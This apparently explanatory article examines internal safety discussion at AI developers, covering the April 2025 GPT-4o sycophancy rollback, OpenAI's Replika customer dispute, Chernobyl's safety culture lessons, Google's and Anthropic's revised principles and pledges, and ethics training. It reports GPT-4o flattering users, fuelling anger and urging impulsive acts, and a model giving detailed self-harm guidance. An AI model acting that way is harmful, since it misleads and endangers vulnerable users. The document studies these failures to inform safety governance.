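# Internal safety discussion at AI companies: open debate, trust in leadership and outside speakers

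## What internal safety discussion is and what it is for

Internal safety discussion is the talk among an AI developer's staff and leaders about the harm their work could do and what to do about it. It happens in meetings, memos, training sessions and message channels. Most of it concerns either the release decision (whether, when, to whom and with what limits to make a model available) or the customer decision (whether to serve a particular customer or use, and on what conditions). Companies encourage it through written principles, workshops, open argument with leaders, and talks by outsiders who have had to make such decisions. They spend time on it mainly because the people who decide rarely have all the knowledge they need.

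### A release decision in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic. Its answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. There are two detailed accounts of the episode, OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

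The engineers who trained the update knew what changes it contained. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down.

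Other people at the company had different pieces of information. A team called Model Behavior, responsible for the chatbot's tone, tried the candidate version before launch and found that it pushed too hard to prolong the conversation and praised users too much. Researchers elsewhere in the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. The product team had A/B test results showing that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it and came back to it more often. The investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for users in distress. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other top leaders had received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had forwarded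 them to a few lieutenants.

Neither account suggests that the testers had seen those emails, or that the people who read the emails knew about the new reward signal. Together, the two facts might have made "off" much harder to dismiss, though that is easy to say in hindsight. OpenAI says it weighed good test scores and a positive user trial against the subjective impressions of some expert testers. It decided to launch, and a week later said that this had been the wrong decision.

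The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if what people wrote in the channel never entered the formal test results. The difference matters because it is more serious for a decision-maker to discount a problem that colleagues have named than a vague unease.

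Leaders miss such things partly because their companies are large, and partly because they see the options only after others have narrowed them. OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the April update, which were narrowed to a handful by intelligence and safety scores and then to a favourite by the user trial. Lange, Keeling and colleagues, writing from inside Google, describe the same pattern across technology companies in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023). In their account, largely autonomous teams define the problem and shape the solution before they pass a recommendation upwards. Knowledge can also be lost when the people who have it rank low. At a US National Academies workshop in June 2024, written up in *Safety in Context* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described a group of data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority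 than others on their team, and so gave way on analytic practices they thought important.

### What people confuse it with

Formal risk review is a set procedure that compares measurements with limits fixed in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version. The developer first states a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, so that when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, the safeguards must reach a matching strength. A named owner manages each risk, the board oversees senior management, and independent auditors can challenge both. The companies' own safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them,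 are similar but less strict.

A review of this kind mostly covers the questions that somebody thought to include. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. In discussion, people can raise a danger for which no test exists. Open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of risks, can also find such dangers, and Campos and colleagues require it for that reason. But discussion in a Slack channel cannot block a launch. It can lead to changes in the formal review, and after the rollback OpenAI promised both a sycophancy test and a rule that behaviour problems could stop a release even when the metrics looked good.

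External whistleblowing means taking a concern to a regulator, a journalist or the public. Scholars of workplace speech tend to treat it separately. Elizabeth Morrison's second review of their research covers only informal, discretionary communication directed upwards and excludes external whistleblowing, according to Psych Safety's online summary, *Employee Voice and Silence*. Internal safety discussion also excludes it, but includes talk between colleagues and from leaders to staff. Employees do sometimes talk to outsiders, though. Some of those who spoke to the New York Times did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, and without them outsiders would know only OpenAI's version of the April launch.

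Public relations is the hardest of the three to separate from internal discussion, because the same text can serve both. In its post on sycophancy, OpenAI frankly admitted error, and it wrote the post for its users in the week they were complaining. The company conceded facts against its own interest, but the post does not prove that staff heard the same account, or heard it early enough to object.

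### Safety culture, voice and silence

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The term appeared in INSAG's report on a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August that year, where experts reviewed the accident (IAEA, *Post-Accident Review Meeting*, 1986). IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) later defined it in full as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention their significance warrants. In plain terms, it is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule settles the matter.

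INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must build, and the response of staff working within it. It wanted staff to have a questioning attitude (what can go wrong, and do I know enough to proceed?), take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. It held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. It also expected most organisations to reply "But this is what we do already", so it supplied long lists of questions for examining themselves. The idea has since reached AI policy, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a healthy "risk culture".

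A detail that emerged after the Vienna meeting shows what the phrase "safety culture" is about. The reactor's control rods had a design flaw that meant inserting them to shut the reactor down could, under certain conditions, raise the power at first. Engineers discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but he did not, and the plants never adopted the operating restrictions he had recommended. People apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Almost exactly those conditions arose at Chernobyl, where the operators did not know that withdrawing so many rods made the reactor less stable. In its 1992 review of the accident for the IAEA, INSAG still judged that the operators had acted badly, but it now also found deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet bodies that designed,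 ran and regulated the reactors.

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns, opinions or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation. Silence is withholding such input, so an engineer is silent about a risk only if they have noticed it and said nothing.

*Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, concluded that voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back concerns) are independent. Voice was more strongly related to perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, while silence was more strongly related to psychological safety. The same employee can therefore raise several concerns and hold back the most important one, so a company learns little about withheld concerns by counting the ones it receives.

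*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief among team members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. In practice, this means they can speak up, ask a question or admit an error without being punished or humiliated. Psychological safety differs from getting on well, since a close-knit team can suppress disagreement. Psych Safety's summary page of the same title credits this distinction to Edmondson's paper. At the National Academies workshop, Edmondson said that oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent and fear of being thought negative keep people from raising safety concerns.

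None of these obviously explains what happened in April 2025, when the Model Behavior team spoke up but did not prevail. If Sherf and colleagues are right about perceived impact, the risk after such a defeat is that the team won't speak up next time, even if nobody has punished it.

Companies try to shape internal safety discussion with hard and soft controls. Lange and colleagues use "hard controls" to mean explicit plans, policies and procedures, such as codes of conduct, review boards and speak-up training. Soft controls are the prevailing but unwritten values, expectations and assumptions. Training counts as a hard control even when it is meant to change the soft ones. Lange and colleagues think hard controls are necessary but insufficient, because review boards mostly get involved after a team has made its main design choices, and a course alone does not equip anyone to persuade a team.

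Soft controls can also work against safety. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, and staff can tell from such a measure which arguments will succeed, even without a written rule. Badly chosen hard controls can also harm safety. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them to stop reporting accidents.

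### Four jobs

Internal safety discussion can serve four purposes. It can inform staff of harms they would not otherwise connect with their own work, bring out knowledge that only some of them have, and improve decisions. It can also make leaders answerable to staff, which requires leaders to give their reasons to people who know enough to dispute them, and allows those people to raise the matter again if the reasons turn out to be bad.

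A practice can do one of these well and fail at another. The testing before the April launch brought out at least some of what the testers knew, but it did not improve the decision. Two months later Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk inside the company on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. He said employees came to him afterwards to tell him how much the work mattered, describe the troubles of relatives and friends, and offer to help. The talk seems to have informed staff well, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no decision that changed because of it.

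In an older case, from 2020, OpenAI was selling access to its language model to Replika, an app whose users built chatbot companions and often fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and others argued that the customer was too risky, while other staff argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The nuclear precedent helps less here because everyone at a power station agrees that a meltdown is a harm, whereas OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether there was any harm to prevent.

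OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. The internal discussion seems to have improved a decision, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish that it caused the split. But the lessons staff had learned did not last well. Five years later, the company was still not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

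Answerability is the purpose of internal discussion that leaves the least evidence. OpenAI gave the public its reasons for the April launch, but it is unclear from either account whether its leaders gave reasons to the Model Behavior team, before or after the launch. The reporters describe an impromptu war room in which the ChatGPT teams worked out what had gone wrong, but that is different from explaining to colleagues why the launch went ahead despite their doubts.

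### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of what outsiders know about these practices comes from the companies, whose statements are often the only source on procedure and include only what the company chose to publish. Press reports can reveal more, but they rely on people whom readers cannot always identify. For example, the claim that trial users returned more often to the April version rests on four unnamed employees. Former staff such as Krueger speak under their own names and saw the arguments at first hand, though they may remember their own warnings more favorably than a written record from the time would show.

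Few studies come from inside technology firms. Lange and colleagues draw on more than 50 workshops at Google over two years, but they worked with the programme they describe, and they state that their paper makes a conceptual case and does not measure whether the workshops are effective. There is much more research on voice, silence and psychological safety, including controlled experiments, but most of it comes from other kinds of workplace. How far it applies to a company training frontier models is an open question.

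The investigation of the Chernobyl accident shows the risk of relying on self-reporting. At the Vienna meeting in 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators and did not mention a flaw in the control rods. INSAG's first report gave their view prominence, although it also touched on weaknesses in the reactor's design. Six years later, INSAG corrected the record and wrote that its original account would certainly have been different had it known about the flaw.

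## What written principles can and cannot do

OpenAI launched its sycophantic update in April 2025 even though its own Model Spec, which staff and the public could read, discouraged sycophancy. Written principles (published or internal statements of values and limits, such as ethics codes and company AI principles) are probably the easiest way for a company to get its staff thinking about harm. People often dismiss them as insincere, which may be fair in particular cases, but a stronger argument against them applies even to sincere companies.

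### The argument that principles are not enough

The argument has four premises: principles are general, they conflict in real cases, the text often doesn't specify who weighs them against each other, and the people who wrote them can change them. If all this is true, a company with good principles and staff who believe in them can still make the decision that the principles were meant to prevent.

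In its current AI Principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). This is so general that hardly anyone would object to it, but an engineer deciding whether to build a certain tool for a certain customer must still judge what "appropriate" means, and two engineers can disagree about that in good faith.

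More precise drafting has limits, because a company may be unable to tell whether even a fairly clear rule applies. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally tied stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) later reported that these levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. In biology, the company could not tell whether its models had reached the relevant level. They passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in.

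Conflict between written principles is easiest to see with a single customer. In April 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Google's models for classified work. A year earlier Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, had written that companies and governments with shared values should together build AI that "supports national security", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Google removes language on weapons from public AI principles*. The Pentagon is the defence ministry of a democracy and was asking for lawful uses, so Google should serve it under that principle. But Google's principles also promise oversight, due diligence and feedback, which mean little unless somebody at Google can see what the customer does with the model. Google's staff would be largely unable to see this on classified work, which implies that Google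 should refuse. More than 600 employees made this argument in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They wrote that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

Both principles are sensible, and Google could try to reconcile them in several ways. It could rank one above the other, but someone would have to choose the ranking, and it might give a bad answer for the next customer. It could also serve the customer on conditions. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Alex Turner drafted along these lines while he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His terms would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and permitted uses such as missile defence.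 They might have satisfied both principles, but the Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful uses" and had dropped Anthropic two months earlier for insisting on limits. That leaves weighing benefits against harms, which is how Turner describes Google's own test, but it is hard to estimate the harm from uses that one will never see. The principles help to frame the question, but a person has to answer it, and Google decided to sign.

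It is often unclear who does the weighing. Turner sent his proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who said he would not hear back for months. Google signed within weeks, and Turner writes that he still doesn't know what happened to the proposal. This is one man's account, and Google may have weighed the question carefully without his seeing it, but he tried hard to find the people doing the weighing and did not find them.

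Many written principles don't say who weighs the considerations, but a company can fix this by writing down who decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on a risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

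The premise about change is harder to avoid, because a company can't bind itself with a text it is free to rewrite. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. They can change any part of it, but they have to publish the new version and log the changes.

The argument shows that principles are not enough, but they could still be useful. An experiment has tested whether they affect people's choices at all.

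### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. It intends the code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, using 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

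Each participant read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of a fictional company that they had just joined as lead developer. In the control version (34 students and 56 professionals), the backbone of the company's culture was "strong ethical standards". In the other (29 students and 49 professionals), it was the ACM code, shown in a short form with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 short written dilemmas in random order. The researchers took most of these from questions that programmers had posted online about matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers, and adapted the rest from an earlier study of business students. For each dilemma, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

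McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups' answers on each of the 11 vignettes, correcting for multiple tests. They found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Some students may not have read the code, but excluding the two who had neither opened the full text nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page did not change the result.

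This result has limits. The control group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measures what the code adds to that statement, which is less than what it would add if people had been told nothing. Some vignettes also left little room for the code to change answers. When one asked whether to copy company data onto a personal drive to continue working at home, only one of the 63 students said yes. The groups were also small. On the vignette about collecting user data, 52% of the students who saw the code chose the second of the two actions, against 35% of the controls, and among professionals the figures were 59% and 46%. These gaps may well be due to chance, since some gaps are bound to appear across 11 vignettes, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that large. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might yield significant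 results, and that they measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

Earlier research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, the earliest being a 1979 laboratory experiment by Hegarty and Sims. They also cite two that found no significant effect, and they modelled their own study on one of these, by Cleek and Leonard. There seems to be no later replication with software developers. Codes probably help a little in some cases, but apparently nobody has shown that they help software developers.

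One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an official test. After the questionnaire, participants could say whether any vignette had reminded them of a news story. Nineteen students and only one professional mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 students had been willing to build the test-evading software, while the response counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had been. If the two groups of students were really alike, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 77 tries (p = .013). Among the professionals, 42 of 105 chose to build the software.

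McNamara and colleagues tentatively suggest that seeing the connection between their own decisions and notorious cases may help developers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Because the researchers randomly assigned only who saw the code, the students who knew about Volkswagen may have differed from the rest in other ways. Students who follow the news or already care about corporate misconduct, for example, may be less inclined to cheat whatever stories they have heard. The numbers are also very small. If two of the 19 had answered the other way, the difference would no longer have been significant. The vignette also nearly reproduced the scandal, so the students needed only to recognise it. The study did not test whether a story about car engines would make anyone more careful about a chatbot.

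### Google's AI Principles, 2018 to 2026

In the experiment the code stayed the same throughout. Companies revise theirs, and Google's is the best-known example. It began with a protest. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract, and wrote its AI Principles in response to the outcry, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an American campaign group.)

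The principles Google published that June listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same year, DeepMind, Hassabis, Jeff Dean (now Google's former chief scientist) and others signed an outside pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

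Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. It announced the change in a post titled *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, where a reader could easily have missed it. The post opened with the company's progress in AI and its annual transparency reports. In his *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, Senator Markey complained that the post's closest mention of the change was a line about pursuing AI responsibly throughout its development and deployment.

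Hassabis and Manyika justified the new approach by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape, according to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025). They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI researcher quoted in the South China Morning Post, objected that the removal erased the work of many people in ethical AI and activism at the company. Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* reported the complaint that Google had acted without input from its employees, even though employees had forced the company to write the principles.

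Turner makes a better objection to the geopolitical argument. Even if democracies must adopt military AI or lose to authoritarian states, it doesn't follow that Google must supply whatever a democratic government asks for, because it could offer some uses and withhold others. But the government may refuse to buy on those terms, as the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic showed. Turner replies that Google could then at least have lobbied Congress for legal safeguards.

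In his shorter essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner reports that Hassabis has since said "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis seems to mean that Google still weighs benefits against harms. Turner answers that a principle is something one commits to in advance, so as not to talk oneself out of it later, and that nobody can violate a promise to decide when the time comes. He seems right about the purpose of a prohibition, but a company that weighs each case may still refuse some of them. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and he counts that in its favour. But in 2025 staff and outsiders lost the ability to know beforehand which contracts Google would refuse.

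Google has continued to invoke the principles. Richardson and King (2026) present *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* as an account of how the company applies them to its products and research. Two months later, on the day of the employees' letter, Google signed the Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays the terms from The Information, which relied on a single source. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters on request. The contract also includes a statement that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight".

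That wording has the same problem of generality. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Information that "should not be used for" carries no legal weight, so using the system in those ways would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a human between the identification of a target and the order to fire. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against such uses.

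The 2018 text might not have prevented this deal. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so a lawyer could have argued that the prohibition did not apply. But employees who opposed the contract would have had a specific company promise to cite, and Google would have had to explain why the promise did not cover this case. Some of those employees have since left, including Turner, who resigned in June 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts.

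### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's reversal is harder to judge, because the company argued for it openly and at length. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies it as the first framework of its kind from any company. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would put matching safeguards in place, or pause if it could not do so in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which covered training more powerful models as well as releasing them.

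Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional form of Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had changed the policy several times before then. In October 2024, for example, it lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, arguing that frequent testing crowded out better testing, but said it was keeping the commitment.

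The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

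Anthropic adds that one company might not be able to achieve the highest levels of safeguard alone. It cites a report in which RAND judged that securing model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating such measures by the time they were needed, but they were not. The company says it could have kept the pledge in name by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

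Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic would delay until it could do the same. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation. Neither commitment applies when the race is close and some competitors are careless, which is when a pause might matter most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, retains a section of commitments related to competitors.

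Critics reacted to the change in different ways. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute saw the pledge as the core of Anthropic's safety effort. In the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she describes it as a promise to stop building systems if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, seems never to have believed it. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discuss his remark that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

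Anthropic's reasoning about a lone pause is respectable and quite possibly correct, but it was already available in 2023, when competitors existed and anyone could see that they might not stop. By Anthropic's own description, its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. The company also says that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while others pressed on without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge before having to make that sacrifice. The withdrawal can reasonably be read as honest, since the company no longer expected to honour the promise, and also as evidence that commitments of this kind tend to disappear as they become harder to keep.

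Leaders at both Google and Anthropic removed a specific commitment and kept a general one. Google dropped its list of prohibited applications but kept its language about responsibility, and Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause but kept its aim of managing catastrophic risk. Two cases do not prove much, but a plausible explanation is that a precise principle eventually blocks something the company wants to do, which gives leaders a reason to remove it, while a vague one rarely blocks anything. If that is right, companies cannot fix vague principles just by writing more precise ones, because the precise ones may not last.

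### What principles are good for

Written principles have still done some good. They give staff a shared vocabulary, and McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work on business ethics which held that codes help employees think about ethical problems before they arise. Anthropic says that requiring safeguards before launch made their importance clear across a large and growing organisation. It says the requirement also pushed it to develop better classifiers, systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put these stronger safeguards into effect in May 2025. The claim is credible because the safeguards exist, though only Anthropic can say how much of the work it would have done without the policy.

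Employees can also keep appealing to written principles after the text has changed. In February 2026, a year after Google removed its prohibitions, Turner asked colleagues in an internal channel how they could make sure that "our AI Principles hold firm" against pressure for offensive military use. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. They evidently shared an idea of what the principles stood for that no longer quite matched the text.

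Written principles can also give a company grounds to refuse work. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, which Turner attributes to the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted on contractual limits against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon barred it from defence work and labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Turner says the company was defending limits already in its contract, while the Washington Post reported that it was trying to add them. In either case, Anthropic could state exactly what it was refusing, which is easier when a company has set its limits beforehand. Google's leaders later abandoned its written limits, and it is difficult to say how much credit for such refusals belongs to the limits and how much to leaders who were prepared to lose the customer.

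An employee can use a principle in much the same way on a smaller scale. If the employee objects that "we promised not to do this," the manager has to explain the decision, whereas the manager could overrule "I don't like this customer" as a preference. The general wording that Google adopted in 2025 is less useful here, because the manager can reply that the oversight is appropriate.

Finally, other people can hold a company to a principle it has published. Markey, EPIC and the newspapers could call what Google did in 2025 a broken promise only because the promise was on the company's website. A record of this kind can also affect customers. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned a military contract after the 2018 protests and they worried it might back out again.

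Public standards also influence individuals. Turner built much of his campaign around the pledge that Dean had signed in 2018. He organised a petition to Dean with about 250 signatures and persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Dean did not prevent the Pentagon contract, and he left Google that summer. Turner regards the departure as honouring the pledge, but notes that no public information connects it with the contract.

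Turner concludes that society cannot depend on principled people standing firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted voluntary frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and these have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says that such laws are starting to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A developer covered by these laws may still revise its framework but can no longer go without one.

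## Training and workshops on a team's own projects

A written principle doesn't affect a product until someone building it sees that the principle applies. Companies try to make this happen with courses, which teach individual employees to recognise harm, and with workshops, in which an existing team discusses the harm its own project could do. Courses can reach many more people, but employees can learn a lot from one without their team changing how it makes decisions.

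### Courses for individual employees

Google launched a Technology Ethics course in 2019, the year after it published its AI Principles. The course covered the philosophy of the subject and how to judge whether an AI application might cause physical, psychological, social or environmental harm. A little over 800 people took it in its first year or so. A second course, AI Principles in Practice, followed in late 2019. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), this course taught staff to recognise, resolve and escalate problems under the principles. More than 2,000 employees took it in person before the pandemic closed the offices. Google then turned it into an hour of online self-study, and by the end of 2020 more than 10,000 people had taken it. Google made a version compulsory for Cloud staff who deal with customers, and 5,000 of them took it.

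In 2021 Google added an introduction for new technical hires that covered each of its AI principles and the applications it would not pursue. Some employees will therefore have learned limits that Google dropped in 2025.

Google also ran a more demanding programme that year, a fellowship for members of its Employee Resource Groups (staff networks), alongside a series of talks by outside experts. It chose 27 fellows from 191 applicants. They studied the principles, then wrote and presented hypothetical case studies on topics including genome datasets and the moderation of Covid-19 content. Writing a case probably teaches more than an hour of self-study, because the writer has to decide who could be harmed and which principles conflict. But few people took part, and the cases were not their own projects.

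Microsoft reports in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of its business conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. In 2026 it introduced learning paths for different roles, and since January it has held more than 45 sessions on responsible AI with over 4,000 attendees. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how the agents could be attacked or go wrong.

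These figures are self-reported and measure attendance, so Microsoft's 99% completion rate is weak evidence of what its staff learned. Google's figures are also five or six years old, and neither company's reports show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta teach their staff.

After a good course, every engineer on a team may privately conclude that their project needs more testing, yet the team may still not act. Lange and colleagues, who developed a workshop method at Google, list several possible reasons. The engineers may fear endless analysis, lack a shared vocabulary, doubt that they can handle a difficult conversation, or not know how to turn a moral worry into a design change. Another possible obstacle is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where people keep following a norm they privately reject, typically because each assumes that the others accept it.

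There is a little evidence that people don't apply what they learn in courses to their later work. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), an instructor in AI software engineering said that students learned a method for tracing failures back to their causes but showed no sign of using it later. This is one teacher's impression, but it fits with the experiment in which reading a code of ethics did not detectably change developers' answers. Courses can still be useful for simpler things, such as teaching salespeople where to report a worrying customer. An hour may be enough for that.

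### Google's Moral Imagination workshop, step by step

Lange and colleagues call their method Moral Imagination, by which they mean the ability to notice that one's own view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations. They want engineers to regard the moral consequences of their work as part of the job, and they try to build three abilities in a team. Ethical awareness means noticing the values, rights and risks that a decision affects. Deliberation and decision-making means reasoning through conflicts between them. Commitment means turning the result into concrete plans. A team with only ethical awareness may see a danger but have no way to decide what to do about it.

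The workshop takes one or two days, and teams volunteer for it. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, recommend groups of 8 to 16. Before the workshop, the facilitators meet whoever asked for it so they can fit the material to the project. Suppose twelve people are adding memory to a companion chatbot so it can recall what a user told it weeks ago. They plan to turn memory on for everybody in ten weeks and judge it by how many users come back. At the meeting, the facilitators would learn about the deadline and the measure of success, and perhaps that the team lead had signed up the other eleven.

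In the reflection step, the team states the values it thinks its work serves, agrees on which matter most, and checks its plans against them. The chatbot team might say that memory spares people from explaining a bereavement twice. Somebody may then point out that return visits are counted the same way whether users come back because the chatbot helped them or because they have stopped talking to anyone else.

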